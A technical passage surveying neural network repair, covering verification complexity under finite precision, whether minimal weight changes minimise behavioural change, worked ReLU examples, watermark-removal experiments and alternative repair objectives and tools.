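Computers store inputs and intermediate values with finite precision too. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) study how this affects verification. They compare linear specifications with bit-vector specifications, which can place conditions on individual bits of the inputs and outputs. The table gives the complexity of deciding whether an input with the specified behaviour exists.

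| How the problem describes the network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational weights and arithmetic | NP-complete | Not applicable |
| Weights already in a finite-precision format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights, with a separately stated fixed-point format or floating-point format of constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
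| Rational weights, with any separately stated floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class open |

The higher complexity in the last two rows depends on how the precision is specified. Writing "1,000,000 bits" takes only a few characters, but a number in that format can be a million bits long, so an input can be exponentially longer than the problem description. This gap disappears if the weights are already in the format, because each weight then takes up the full number of bits. Wurm's summary mentions only PSPACE-completeness for bit-vector specifications, without this distinction.

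The finite-precision setting that Alsmann and colleagues use also applies to repair, which they do not study. If the weights and inputs are in a finite-precision format, both are short strings, and running the network takes polynomial time. Deciding whether some permitted weights work for all inputs is therefore in Σ₂ᵖ. The reduction from backdoor detection needs only simple values such as ½, 1 and 2, and enough bits to count the clauses, so this version is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Any rise in complexity to ∃∀ℝ comes from treating the weights as exact real numbers, as most solvers used for repair do.

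## Does the smallest change in weights give the smallest change in behaviour?

The case for minimising weight distance rests on the hypothesis that smaller changes in weights cause smaller changes in behaviour. Goldberger and colleagues argue that a minimal change is "less likely to change the behavior of the network for other inputs", where that behaviour is currently acceptable. Refaeli and Katz also seek the smallest change to preserve the network's behaviour outside the list of faulty inputs. Neither paper proves this hypothesis. According to *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), changing even a single weight can affect a network's output globally.

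### A bound on the change in outputs

A small weight change does limit how far the outputs can move. Suppose only one layer changes and none of its weights moves by more than δ. For a given network input, let S be the sum of the absolute values of that layer's inputs. Then each weighted sum the layer computes changes by at most δS.

1. Each weighted sum in the layer moves by at most δS, because each weight change is multiplied by one of those values.
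2. Applying the ReLU never increases a difference, so each neuron's value also moves by at most δS.
3. In the next layer, a weighted sum moves by at most δS times the sum of the absolute weights into that neuron. Let R be the largest such sum in the layer. Each later layer contributes a factor of this kind.

No output can therefore change by more than δ × S × R₁ × … × Rₖ, where the R factors belong to the k layers after the changed one. The lead of one label over another can change by at most twice that amount, so an input keeps its label if that label leads every other by more than 2δSR₁…Rₖ. For an L1 distance of ε, the same bounds hold with δS replaced by ε times the largest absolute value entering the changed layer.

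When the first layer of the small network changes, S is |x₁| + |x₂| and R is 2, so a lead can change by at most 4δ(|x₁| + |x₂|). On (2,1), label 2 leads by 6 and that lead can change by at most 12δ, so every first-layer change with δ below 0.5 preserves the label. This includes every minimal repair of (3,4) that allows ties, since those have δ = 2/7.

On (3,4), label 2 leads by 4, and a first-layer change of size δ can reduce that lead by at most 28δ, so no first-layer repair can be smaller than 1/7. The true minimum is 2/7, twice this bound, because the bound allows both hidden neurons to move as far as possible in opposite directions, while the minimal repair moves only one.

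It becomes much looser in deep networks, because it assumes that every later layer passes on the change in full and that no two effects cancel. If five later layers each have R = 10, the bound includes a factor of 100,000. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, give a bound for changes to all layers. In a fully connected network with L layers and at most W neurons per layer, the outputs move by a total of at most

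max(‖x‖∞, 1) × L × W² × R^(L−1) × δ

Here ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute input value, and R is at least 1 and at least as large as the sum of the absolute weights into any neuron, before or after the change. For the 2/7 repair of (3,4), the formula gives 27.4, but the outputs change by a total of 4.

The single-layer bound also shows which other inputs might change label after a minimal repair. If only the output layer changes to correct one input, with ties allowed and any new label acceptable, the smallest L∞ change is exactly that input's lead divided by 2S. The bound guarantees that another input keeps its label only if its ratio of lead to S is higher than the corrected input's. When the wrong label had a large lead relative to S, even a minimal repair may therefore leave few other inputs with that guarantee.

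### What the minimal repairs do to other inputs

The small network has no biases, so its label depends only on the direction of the input. Angles can therefore measure how much of the input plane a repair affects. Before the repair, the network outputs label 1 on a cone of 108.4° and label 2 on another cone of 108.4°. In the remaining directions both hidden neurons are zero, so the labels tie.

The table shows the hand-calculated effects of several minimal repairs of (3,4). An input loses its label if the repair makes the other label win or the two labels tie. As before, a₁ and a₂ are the changes to the weights into h₁, b₁ and b₂ are the changes to those into h₂, and c₂ and d₂ are the changes to those from h₂ into y₁ and y₂, respectively.

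| Layer and requirement | Changes | L∞ distance | Inputs that lose label 1 | Inputs that lose label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, tie allowed | b₁ = b₂ = −2/7 | 0.286 | 0° | 10.3° |
| Output, tie allowed | c₂ = 1, d₂ = −1 | 1 | 0° | 108.4° |
| First, margin 0.1 | a₁ = a₂ = 0.721, b₁ = 0, b₂ = −0.5 | 0.721 | 108.4° | 11.9° |
| First, margin 0.1 | a₁ = a₂ = 0.721, b₁ = b₂ = −2/7 | 0.721 | 108.4° | 108.4° |
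| Output, margin 0.1 | c₂ = 1.025, d₂ = −1.025 | 1.025 | 0° | 108.4° |

With ties allowed, the output-layer repair changes the outputs to h₁ and −h₁. Since h₁ is never negative, label 2 never wins. The solver could also have changed the two weights from h₁ without increasing the L∞ distance, but label 2 would still never win, because label 1's lead is a non-negative multiple of h₁ in every minimal L∞ repair of this layer.

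The first-layer repair does much less damage. It makes the second hidden neuron zero wherever x₁ > 0 and 4x₁/3 ≤ x₂ < 2x₁. The first neuron was already zero there, so label 2 now ties where it used to win. All other inputs keep their label. The smaller weight change also affects fewer inputs, so the hypothesis holds here.

With the margin, the hypothesis fails because the first-layer repairs are smaller than the output-layer repair but change the label of more inputs. The repair with b₁ = b₂ = −2/7 is the worst. Where both hidden neurons are positive, it makes label 1's lead (x₁ + x₂)/70, so label 1 wins when x₁ + x₂ is positive and label 2 wins when it is negative. Originally the reverse was true, so every input there that was not tied changes label.

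Some of this damage is unavoidable in such a small network. Let D be the first neuron's weighted sum minus the second's, after any change to the first layer. If (1,0) keeps label 2 and (0,−1) keeps label 1, D must be negative at (1,0) and positive at (0,−1). Since D is linear, it is then also negative at (0,1), and so D(3,4) = 3D(1,0) + 4D(0,1) is negative. But label 1 can win on (3,4) only if D is positive there. So any first-layer repair that makes label 1 win outright must change the label of (1,0) or (0,−1), whatever its size. Even so, the two first-layer repairs with the margin have equal L∞ distances but differ greatly in how many other inputs they affect.

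### Rescaling changes the distance but not the behaviour

The comparison between layers also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If we multiply every first-layer weight in the small network by a positive number c and divide every output weight by c, the hidden values become c times larger and the outputs stay the same, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). But the sizes of the minimal repairs of (3,4) change.

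| Scale c | Smallest first-layer repair, 2c/7 | Smallest output-layer repair, 1/c | Smaller repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.286 | 1 | First layer |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.5 | Output layer |
| 10 | 2.857 | 0.1 | Output layer |

These hand-calculated L∞ distances allow ties. The two distances are equal when 2c/7 = 1/c, or c² = 3.5, so the output layer needs the smaller change once c exceeds about 1.87. With the 0.1 margin, that threshold falls to about 1.19.

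The repaired networks compute the same functions as before. At c = 1, the smallest one-layer repair with ties allowed affects a 10.3° cone. At c = 2, the smallest such repair stops label 2 from ever winning. Minimising weight distance would therefore produce very different behaviour in two networks that gave identical outputs on every input before the repair.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, use this property of ReLU networks to criticise the theory that trained networks perform well on new data when their training error stays low under small weight changes. They show that rescaling can make a network arbitrarily sensitive to such changes without altering its function, so sensitivity alone cannot explain its performance. They also apply the argument to convolutional layers and networks with biases. For deeper networks without biases, *Minimum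 sharpness* (2021) gives the general rule that multiplying each layer by its own positive factor leaves the function unchanged if the factors multiply to 1.

The units of the inputs have a similar effect. If a program stores pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, dividing the first-layer weights by 255 gives the same outputs and makes every repair of those weights 255 times smaller. The L0 distance is unaffected, because dividing a nonzero weight change by 255 never makes it zero.

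Rescaling can also make the weight distance large without changing behaviour. The small network at c = 2 gives the same output as the original on every input, but its L∞ distance from the original is 2, because one first-layer weight goes from 2 to 4 and another from −2 to −4. Gonon and colleagues point out that bounds based on weight distance can therefore be arbitrarily pessimistic.

Gonon and colleagues propose measuring the change along paths instead of weight by weight. A path runs from an input to an output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. The path distance between two networks is the sum of the absolute changes in these values. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and its outgoing weights by 1/c leaves this distance unchanged, because the two factors cancel on every path through the neuron. They prove that, for an input x, the total change in the outputs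 is at most the path distance times max(‖x‖∞, 1), provided that no weight changes sign.

For the two repairs that allow ties, the path distance is 8/7 in the first layer and 6 in the output layer, at every scale. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, these are also the largest total output changes. The first-layer repair reaches its maximum at (1,1) and the output-layer repair at (1,−1). The theorem does not apply to the output-layer repair with the 0.1 margin, because that repair changes a weight's sign, from −1 to 0.025.

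Limiting how much the outputs change also does not limit how many inputs change label. The first-layer repair that swaps the two labels has a path distance of only about 4.03, less than the 6 of the output-layer repair that allows ties, but it changes the label of twice as many inputs. It reduces the leads almost to zero and reverses them, so the outputs move less than the number of changed labels suggests.

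### Removing watermarks from a digit classifier

In a 2020 watermark experiment, Goldberger and colleagues measured how minimal weight changes affect a network's behaviour on other inputs. Their digit classifier had 150 hidden neurons and 100 watermarks, and was 97% accurate on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. For each watermark, they found the smallest change to the output layer that gave the watermark any other label, once under the L∞ norm and once under the L1 norm, and then measured accuracy on ordinary digits. They also did removals for many different sets of watermarks, removing all the watermarks in a set at once.

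| Watermarks removed | Norm | Average distance | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1 | L∞ | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 1 | L1 | 27.95 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 2 | L∞ | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 2 | L1 | 51.12 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 5 | L∞ | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 5 | L1 | 118.09 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
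| 25 | L∞ | 1.86 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.41 |
| 100 | L∞ | 2.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing one watermark under the L∞ norm lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, even though the change was the smallest possible in that layer. Removing all 100 lowered accuracy below the roughly 10% that random guessing would give.

The two norms affect accuracy differently, probably because they distribute the change differently across the weights. For one watermark, an L1-minimal repair can change only one weight, the one from the hidden neuron with the largest value on that image. Such a repair does not affect digits for which that neuron is zero, but may cause large errors on digits for which it is active. This fits the wide range from 0.56 to 0.97, although Goldberger and colleagues do not test this explanation.

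The L∞ result may also be worse than it needed to be. Only the 300 weights leading to the old and new labels' scores can help remove a single watermark. The other 1,200 can move by any amount up to the limit without increasing the distance, and almost all 1,500 moved in the solution that Goldberger and colleagues plot. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from unnecessary changes. Their figures are for one minimal solution, and another with the same L∞ distance might have preserved more accuracy.

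On average, the L1 solution did less harm than the L∞ solution, even though its L∞ distance was larger. For the watermark plotted in the paper, the L1 solution moved one weight about 110 times as far as the L∞ solution moved any. L1 distance was also only loosely related to damage. From three watermarks to five, the average L1 distance rose from 73.52 to 118.09, but average accuracy stayed at 0.86.

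Behaviour can also change with little effect on test accuracy. In one experiment, the smallest L1 change that removed five watermarks also removed 75 others by altering their labels, and accuracy on digits did not fall significantly. Goldberger and colleagues suggest that hidden dependencies between the watermarks explain this. In ordinary repair, a similar effect could correct related mistakes that nobody had listed, or change labels that someone wanted to keep.

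Watermarks may be a harder case than ordinary mistakes, because the network has been trained to give them their unusual labels. If the unusual label scores far above the next highest, the weight change has to be large too, and the bound covers few other inputs. Goldberger and colleagues conclude that a resilient watermark needs a large gap between the network's two highest scores for it.

### A change of 0.01 that breaks another input

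*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* gives a small counterexample to the hypothesis that the smallest change in weights gives the smallest change in behaviour. In a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, the paper increases one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 to correct the label of (9,0). According to the paper, this change also makes the network mislabel (100,20).

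The published numbers do not produce this result. With them, (9,0) keeps its wrong label and (100,20) keeps its original one. The example works after two corrections, which suggests misprints: the output weight matrix has to be transposed, and the second input has to be (100,2). The network is then

h₁ = ReLU(0.2x₁ + x₂ + 0.2), h₂ = ReLU(0.01x₁ + x₂ − 0.11)

y₁ = 0.5h₁ + 2h₂ − 0.2, y₂ = h₁ − h₂ − 1

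| Input | Correct label | Outputs before | Outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9,0) | 1 | (0.80, 1.00) | (0.94, 0.93) |
| (100,2) | 2 | (16.68, 18.31) | (18.68, 17.31) |

The changed weight multiplies x₁, so increasing it by 0.01 adds 0.09 to the second neuron's weighted sum on (9,0) but 1 on (100,2). A change just large enough to correct a small input can therefore be far too large for a big one. The bound accounts for this through S, which is more than ten times larger for (100,2) than for (9,0).

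### Equal distances with different effects

Comparing repairs with random edits tests more directly whether distance determines behaviour. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, a language model's repairs reduced the error to 0% in the region where the networks had a planted fault, and left accuracy on uniformly sampled requests at 99.995% or higher. Random edits of the same number and sizes left an average error of 51% in that region and reduced overall accuracy to between 46% and 98%. Both sets of edits moved the weights the same distance in L0, L1 and L∞, so the difference in behaviour must come from which weights changed and in which direction.

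This shows that weight distance alone is a poor guide to how a network's behaviour has changed. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the random edits were not repairs.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how well weight distance predicts forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities after further training. They trained a small three-layer network on images of digits and clothing, then continued training on digits alone under many settings. They measured how much accuracy each resulting network lost on clothing and fitted a quadratic curve relating that loss to each of several possible predictors.

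The L1 distance from the original weights explained 34% of the variation in forgetting. The spectral norm of the weight change, which measures how far a matrix can stretch a vector, explained 58%, as did a distance that counts changes more heavily in parameters that matter for the earlier task. The KL divergence, which measured how much the network's output probabilities had changed on the digit task, explained 96%. Shenfeld and colleagues also found cases where forgetting followed small weight changes and cases where large changes led to none.

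The KL result may be less general than this suggests. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the original study's language-model experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), another study of language models, found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and performance lost on other tasks, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Both studies trained models by gradient descent without searching for the smallest change that meets a specification. They show that weight distance is a weak predictor across training methods, but they don't test how well it predicts damage among repairs of the same fault.

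The L0 distance can also depend on the number format used in training, which is a further weakness. Shenfeld and colleagues found that some training runs seemed to change only a few weights because they stored numbers in a 16-bit format, in which very small updates disappear. In a 32-bit format, the same training changed weights throughout the network, and the resulting models performed equally well.

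### Evidence for the hypothesis

The bound supports a limited version of the hypothesis. For every first-layer change of size δ = 2/7 in the small network, it guarantees that the label stays the same on about 53% of the directions in which one label originally won. The guarantee is strongest when δ is small, the later layers have small weights and the other inputs have large leads. It disappears once δ reaches 0.5 in the first layer, so it doesn't cover the first-layer repairs with the 0.1 margin.

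Small changes also do better than needlessly large ones. In the digit experiments with 3M-DNN, greedy search found much smaller changes than random search, and its repaired networks were more accurate. Both searches repaired the same kind of fault in the same network, so the comparison supports avoiding very large changes. It doesn't show that the smallest possible repair is better than a slightly larger one.

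In the first two robotics experiments in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, repairing earlier layers took smaller weight changes and also gave smaller prediction errors. But the program minimised the prediction error directly, and a hidden layer can make non-linear corrections that the output layer cannot, so the smaller weight change may not have caused the lower error.

The evidence is mixed when the size of a repair is measured by the number of weights changed. *RepTran* (2026) repairs Transformer models by changing a selected number of weights. Its tests measured the share of mistakes corrected and the share of previously correct inputs that became wrong. Changing more than 236 weights usually raised both, so smaller repairs tended to do less damage but also corrected fewer mistakes. The best balance came at 944 weights, though it was little better than at 236.

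Sotoudeh and Thakur measure damage as drawdown, the accuracy lost on inputs unrelated to the repair. One of their comparison methods is a version of fine-tuning that penalises the L0 and L∞ size of the change. It also changes only one layer, sets aside a quarter of the repair examples and stops when accuracy on those begins to fall. Even if this version has lower drawdown than ordinary fine-tuning, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the smaller weight change and how much from the other three differences.

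## What else could be minimised?

Wurm wants repairs to be small so that the rest of the network's safety case, the documented argument that it is safe to use, still holds after the change. That aim concerns the network's behaviour, so weight distance serves it only indirectly. A repair method can instead minimise the average change in outputs over some data, or the largest change over a region of inputs. It can also minimise the loss on retained data or the number of decisions that change.

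### Average output change on data

Suppose only one linear layer changes, such as the output layer, and let Δ be the matrix of its weight changes. If u is the vector of values entering the layer on an ordinary input, the layer's outputs change by Δu. The average squared length of this change over the data is

E‖Δu‖² = tr(ΔCΔᵀ), where C = E[uuᵀ]

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. C is the second-moment matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of uᵢuⱼ. Let v be the vector entering the layer on the faulty input, and let r be the output change that the repair must produce there, so that Δv = r. The best Δ follows in three steps:

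1. Introduce a vector λ with one multiplier per output, and form tr(ΔCΔᵀ) − 2λᵀ(Δv − r).
2. Set the derivative with respect to Δ to zero. This gives ΔC = λvᵀ, so Δ = λ(C⁻¹v)ᵀ if C is invertible.
3. Substitute this into Δv = r, which gives λ = r/(vᵀC⁻¹v).

The result is

Δ = r(C⁻¹v)ᵀ / (vᵀC⁻¹v)

The objective is convex, so this is the minimum, and its value is ‖r‖²/(vᵀC⁻¹v). If C is the identity matrix, the formula becomes rvᵀ/‖v‖², which is the smallest change in Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared weight changes).

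Rank-one model editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to change single facts in a language model, uses an update of this form. Hsu and colleagues class ROME as a heuristic without formal correctness guarantees.

The output layer of the small network shows how far the two minima can differ. On (3, 4) the hidden values are (0, 2) and the outputs are (−2, 2). For label 1's output to exceed label 2's by 0.1, it must rise by 4.1 relative to label 2's, and the shortest r that achieves this is (2.05, −2.05). Suppose the network in use receives the inputs (3, 1) and (3, −1) equally often. Their hidden values are (1, 5) and (5, 7), and label 2 has the higher output on both. C then has the rows (13, 20) and (20, 37), which gives C⁻¹v = (−40, 26)/81 and vᵀC⁻¹v = 52/81.

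The table compares the two repairs. The weights into y₂ change by the opposite amounts to those into y₁.

| Quantity minimised | Change to the weights into y₁ | Euclidean norm of Δ | Average squared output change | Outputs on (3, 1) | Outputs on (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | (0, 1.025) | 1.45 | 77.7 | (1.125, −1.125) | (5.175, −5.175) |
| Average output change | (−1.577, 1.025) | 2.66 | 13.1 | (−0.452, 0.452) | (−2.710, 2.710) |

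The second repair moves the weights almost twice as far as the first, but it keeps label 2 on both inputs, while the first keeps it on neither. However, the second repair protects only the kind of input that went into C. It gives label 2 to every input that originally had label 1, such as (0, −1), while the first repair leaves those labels unchanged.

The rescaling that changes weight distance does not change this objective. If a diagonal matrix S rescales the values entering the layer, v becomes Sv, C becomes SCS, and the formula gives ΔS⁻¹. The factors of S cancel, so the repaired network computes the same function as it would without the rescaling. For v = (1, 1), the Euclidean minimum divides the change equally between the two weights, but if the first neuron's values become ten times larger, it assigns 100/101 of the output change to that neuron.

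The protection is incomplete for a hidden layer because rescaling that layer's own neurons changes the size of their weighted sums, and so the value of the objective, even though the network's outputs stay the same. Measuring the change at the network's outputs avoids this problem.

The formula needs inputs but no labels. A layer with d incoming values needs at least d linearly independent samples, since otherwise C has no inverse. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to C makes it invertible but brings back some dependence on scale. If the requirement is a set of linear inequalities instead of an exact r, minimising tr(ΔCΔᵀ) is a convex quadratic program.

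### Largest output change over a region

An average can hide a large change on a rare input. The largest output change over a region X is

max over x in X of ‖f′(x) − f(x)‖∞

where f is the original network, f′ is the repaired one and the norm takes the output that moves furthest. No finite sample can establish this maximum, but a complete verifier can. We give both networks the same input and subtract their outputs, which produces one larger ReLU network. The verifier then looks for an input in X on which some difference exceeds a limit τ, and binary search on τ narrows down the maximum. Layers before the first changed one are identical, so a single copy of them is enough.

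Finding the maximum difference between the outputs of the original and repaired networks is as hard as ordinary verification. If a repair sets every output weight and bias to zero, the difference is the original network's output, so finding its maximum means verifying the original network.

Minimising the largest change in the outputs has the same form as region repair, because there must be a single weight change that keeps the output change within a bound M for all inputs, with M as small as possible. If only the output layer's weights change, by Δ, each input x with hidden values h(x) gives the linear constraints −M ≤ Δh(x) ≤ M. The counterexample loop can therefore alternate between a linear program that computes Δ and a verifier that searches for an input on which the outputs change by more than M.

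The hand-calculated table compares three of the earlier repairs on the square where both inputs of the small network lie between −4 and 4, with ties allowed. Label 2 leads by 4 on the input (3, 4), so any repair must change at least one output by at least 2 there.

| Repair | L∞ distance | Largest change in an output | Directions that lose their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, b₁ = b₂ = −2/7 | 0.286 | 2.29 | 10.3° |
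| First layer, b₂ = −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 28.7° |
| Output layer, c₂ = 1, d₂ = −1 | 1 | 12 | 108.4° |

The second repair achieves the smallest possible value, 2, but its L∞ distance isn't the smallest, and it changes the label in more directions than the first.

### REASSURE's minimality theorem

In 2021 Fu and Li proved a minimality result for this objective in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*. Their tool, REASSURE, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network:

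1. Find the linear region A around the faulty input, which is the set of inputs with the same activation pattern.
2. Solve a linear program for an affine function p(x) = cx + d such that f + p satisfies the specification on A and the largest value of |p| on A is as small as possible.
3. Build a support network g that equals 1 on A and falls to 0 just outside it. A parameter γ controls how steeply it falls.
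4. Add the patch h = ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K) to the network's output, where K is an upper bound on |p| over the whole input domain.

On A, g is 1 and the patch equals p. Where g is 0, the patch is 0 and the outputs stay the same.

The theorem compares this patch with any other ReLU network f̃ that is linear on A and satisfies the specification. For every such f̃ there is a number Γ such that, whenever γ ≥ Γ,

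max over X of |f̃(x) − f(x)| ≥ max over X of |h(x)|

The proof has two parts. On A, f̃ − f is an affine function that satisfies the linear program's constraints, so its largest value is at least the optimum. Outside A, a steep enough support network makes the patch shrink faster than p can grow, so the patch is largest on A.

The theorem covers one region and requires a sufficiently large γ. Fu and Li don't say how large, and leave a lower bound to future work. The condition that f̃ be linear on A excludes networks that are nonlinear there, which can sometimes satisfy linked limits on several outputs with a smaller change.

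If the specification only requires one label to win or tie throughout A, excluding those networks makes no difference. Suppose the largest gap by which the required label trails another on A is 2L. At the input where this gap occurs, any correction must change some output by at least L. Raising the required label's score by L and lowering all the others by L throughout A is a valid affine patch, so it is minimal among all functions, including non-linear ones.

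Fu and Li's worked example appears to contain a misprint. The network is y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), and y must stay between 0 and 2 on the unit square. Their patch, −½x₁ − ½x₂, corrects the output at (1, 1) but lowers it at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3. The patch −½(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) keeps y within both limits throughout the faulty region. It changes the output by at most 1, which is the smallest change that can correct the output at (1, 1).

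The theorem compares output functions, so it doesn't address minimal weight repair. The repaired network also has extra neurons, so its weights don't match the old ones one-to-one. On an aircraft advisory network with about 3,000 parameters, REASSURE added an average of 66 parameters per region. That comes to about 5,700 for all 87 faulty regions, nearly twice as many as the original network had.

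Fu and Li also compared REASSURE with the minimal weight repairs of Goldberger and colleagues on the watermarked digit classifier. Both methods removed all 100 watermarks, but accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at 96.8% with REASSURE and fell to 5.1% with the weight repair. When removing a single watermark, REASSURE changed the outputs near that image slightly more, by an average of 0.090 compared with 0.071 for the weight repair, out of a maximum of 1. Across all digits, its average change rounded to zero, compared with 0.089 for the weight repair. Some of the extra local change may come from a stricter task, since Fu and Li chose the new label in advance, while Goldberger and colleagues accepted any new label.

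A very local repair also corrects little beyond the listed inputs. On another digit classifier, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, REASSURE corrected 100 of the 10,000 test images, which accounts for the whole rise in accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%.

### Loss on retained data and agreement of decisions

If the owner still has some labelled data, the repair can minimise the training loss on it, as Majd and colleagues did with squared error. When the targets are the network's original outputs and only one linear layer changes, the mean squared error is exactly tr(ΔCΔᵀ). If the targets are the correct labels instead, the repair may also fix mistakes that nobody listed. But it can introduce an error on one input if the loss falls enough on others.

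The remaining objective is to keep as many of the old network's decisions as possible, which Cohen and Strichman pursued with soft constraints. It needs only inputs and the old network's labels for them. The outputs for an input may change as long as its label does not. If every label must stay the same, each one adds linear inequalities to an output-layer repair, and these inequalities may have no solution.

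Suppose the small network should keep its labels on (3, 1), (3, −1) and (0, −1) when the output layer changes to correct (3, 4). After any such change, label 1's lead has the form αh₁ + βh₂. Correcting (3, 4) requires β > 0. Keeping label 2 on (3, 1) requires α < −5β, and keeping label 1 on (0, −1) requires α > −β/2. No α satisfies both, so the network can keep at most two of the three labels. In general, a solver needs a binary variable for each input whose label should be kept to find the change that keeps the most labels.

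The table compares the objectives when only the output layer changes and each faulty input has a fixed target label.

| Objective | Data required | Solver | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 or L∞ weight distance | Faulty inputs only | Linear program | Smallest weight change in that layer |
| Average output change | Unlabelled inputs | Closed formula or convex quadratic program | Smallest average change on those inputs, with no limit for any one of them |
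| Largest output change | A region, but no samples | Linear program in a loop with a complete verifier | A limit on the change for every input in the region |
| Loss on retained data | Inputs with target outputs or labels | Convex optimisation, for the usual losses | Smallest average loss on those inputs |
| Agreement of decisions | Unlabelled inputs | Linear program to keep all labels, mixed-integer program to keep as many as possible | Same label on each retained input whose constraint holds |

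In every row, the solver treats the specification on the listed faulty inputs as a hard constraint, so the repair satisfies it. If the repair changes a hidden layer, the exact versions need binary variables for the ReLUs. Gradient descent avoids these variables but doesn't prove that the repair is minimal.

### What recent repair tools minimise

None of the following tools from 2025 and 2026 has a proof that its total weight change is minimal. PROF, from *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, comes closest. It aims to make a network give the same decision to people who differ only in protected attributes such as gender or age. Gradient descent first adjusts the earlier layers to reduce a fairness loss plus the ordinary classification loss. A mixed-integer program then minimises the L1 change to the final layer's weights and bias. The program needs one binary variable per repair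 input, whatever the size of the network.

The first step puts no limit on the weight change, so the total may be far from minimal. The second step is not exactly minimal either, because it enforces fairness on an over-approximation of the final layer's possible inputs. PROF's own example shows the effect. The network is

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

with x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and the sign of y must be the same throughout. By hand calculation, the smallest L1 change to the final layer is 0.075. With PROF's linear bounds on h₁ and h₂ the minimum rises to about 0.098, and with simple interval bounds it is about 0.129. PROF guarantees fairness for everyone who counts as similar to one of the 100 repair inputs. Its test networks come from two earlier verification studies, and the paper does not state their sizes.

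In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose which neurons to repair using Shapley values, which divide a result among its contributors. They then use an evolutionary search to minimise a weighted sum of the remaining violation, the accuracy lost on clean data, a distance between activations and the squared weight change. In one setting for removing backdoors, the accuracy term has a coefficient of 20 and the weight term 0.001. The search does not prove that the violation is gone or that the change is minimal. The test networks range from four-layer classifiers to the image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet18.

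WARP gives stronger guarantees on individual inputs. Hsu and colleagues minimise the squared weight change plus a penalty for unmet repair constraints. They check the final margins on the actual network, and in their tests on two Transformer classifiers every repaired and retained input had the right label. However, each round minimises the change from the current weights rather than the original ones, so the total change need not be minimal even if every step is. Before the first round, the tool may also fine-tune the layer, and the objective doesn't include that change.

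Other tools don't frame repair in terms of weight distance. *PRUNE* adds a patch, as REASSURE does, and its first objective is correct output on the faulty inputs. *DeepProv* (2025) applies repair actions to selected neurons and reports accuracy under attack and on ordinary inputs. Its tests include a digit classifier with three layers it can act on.
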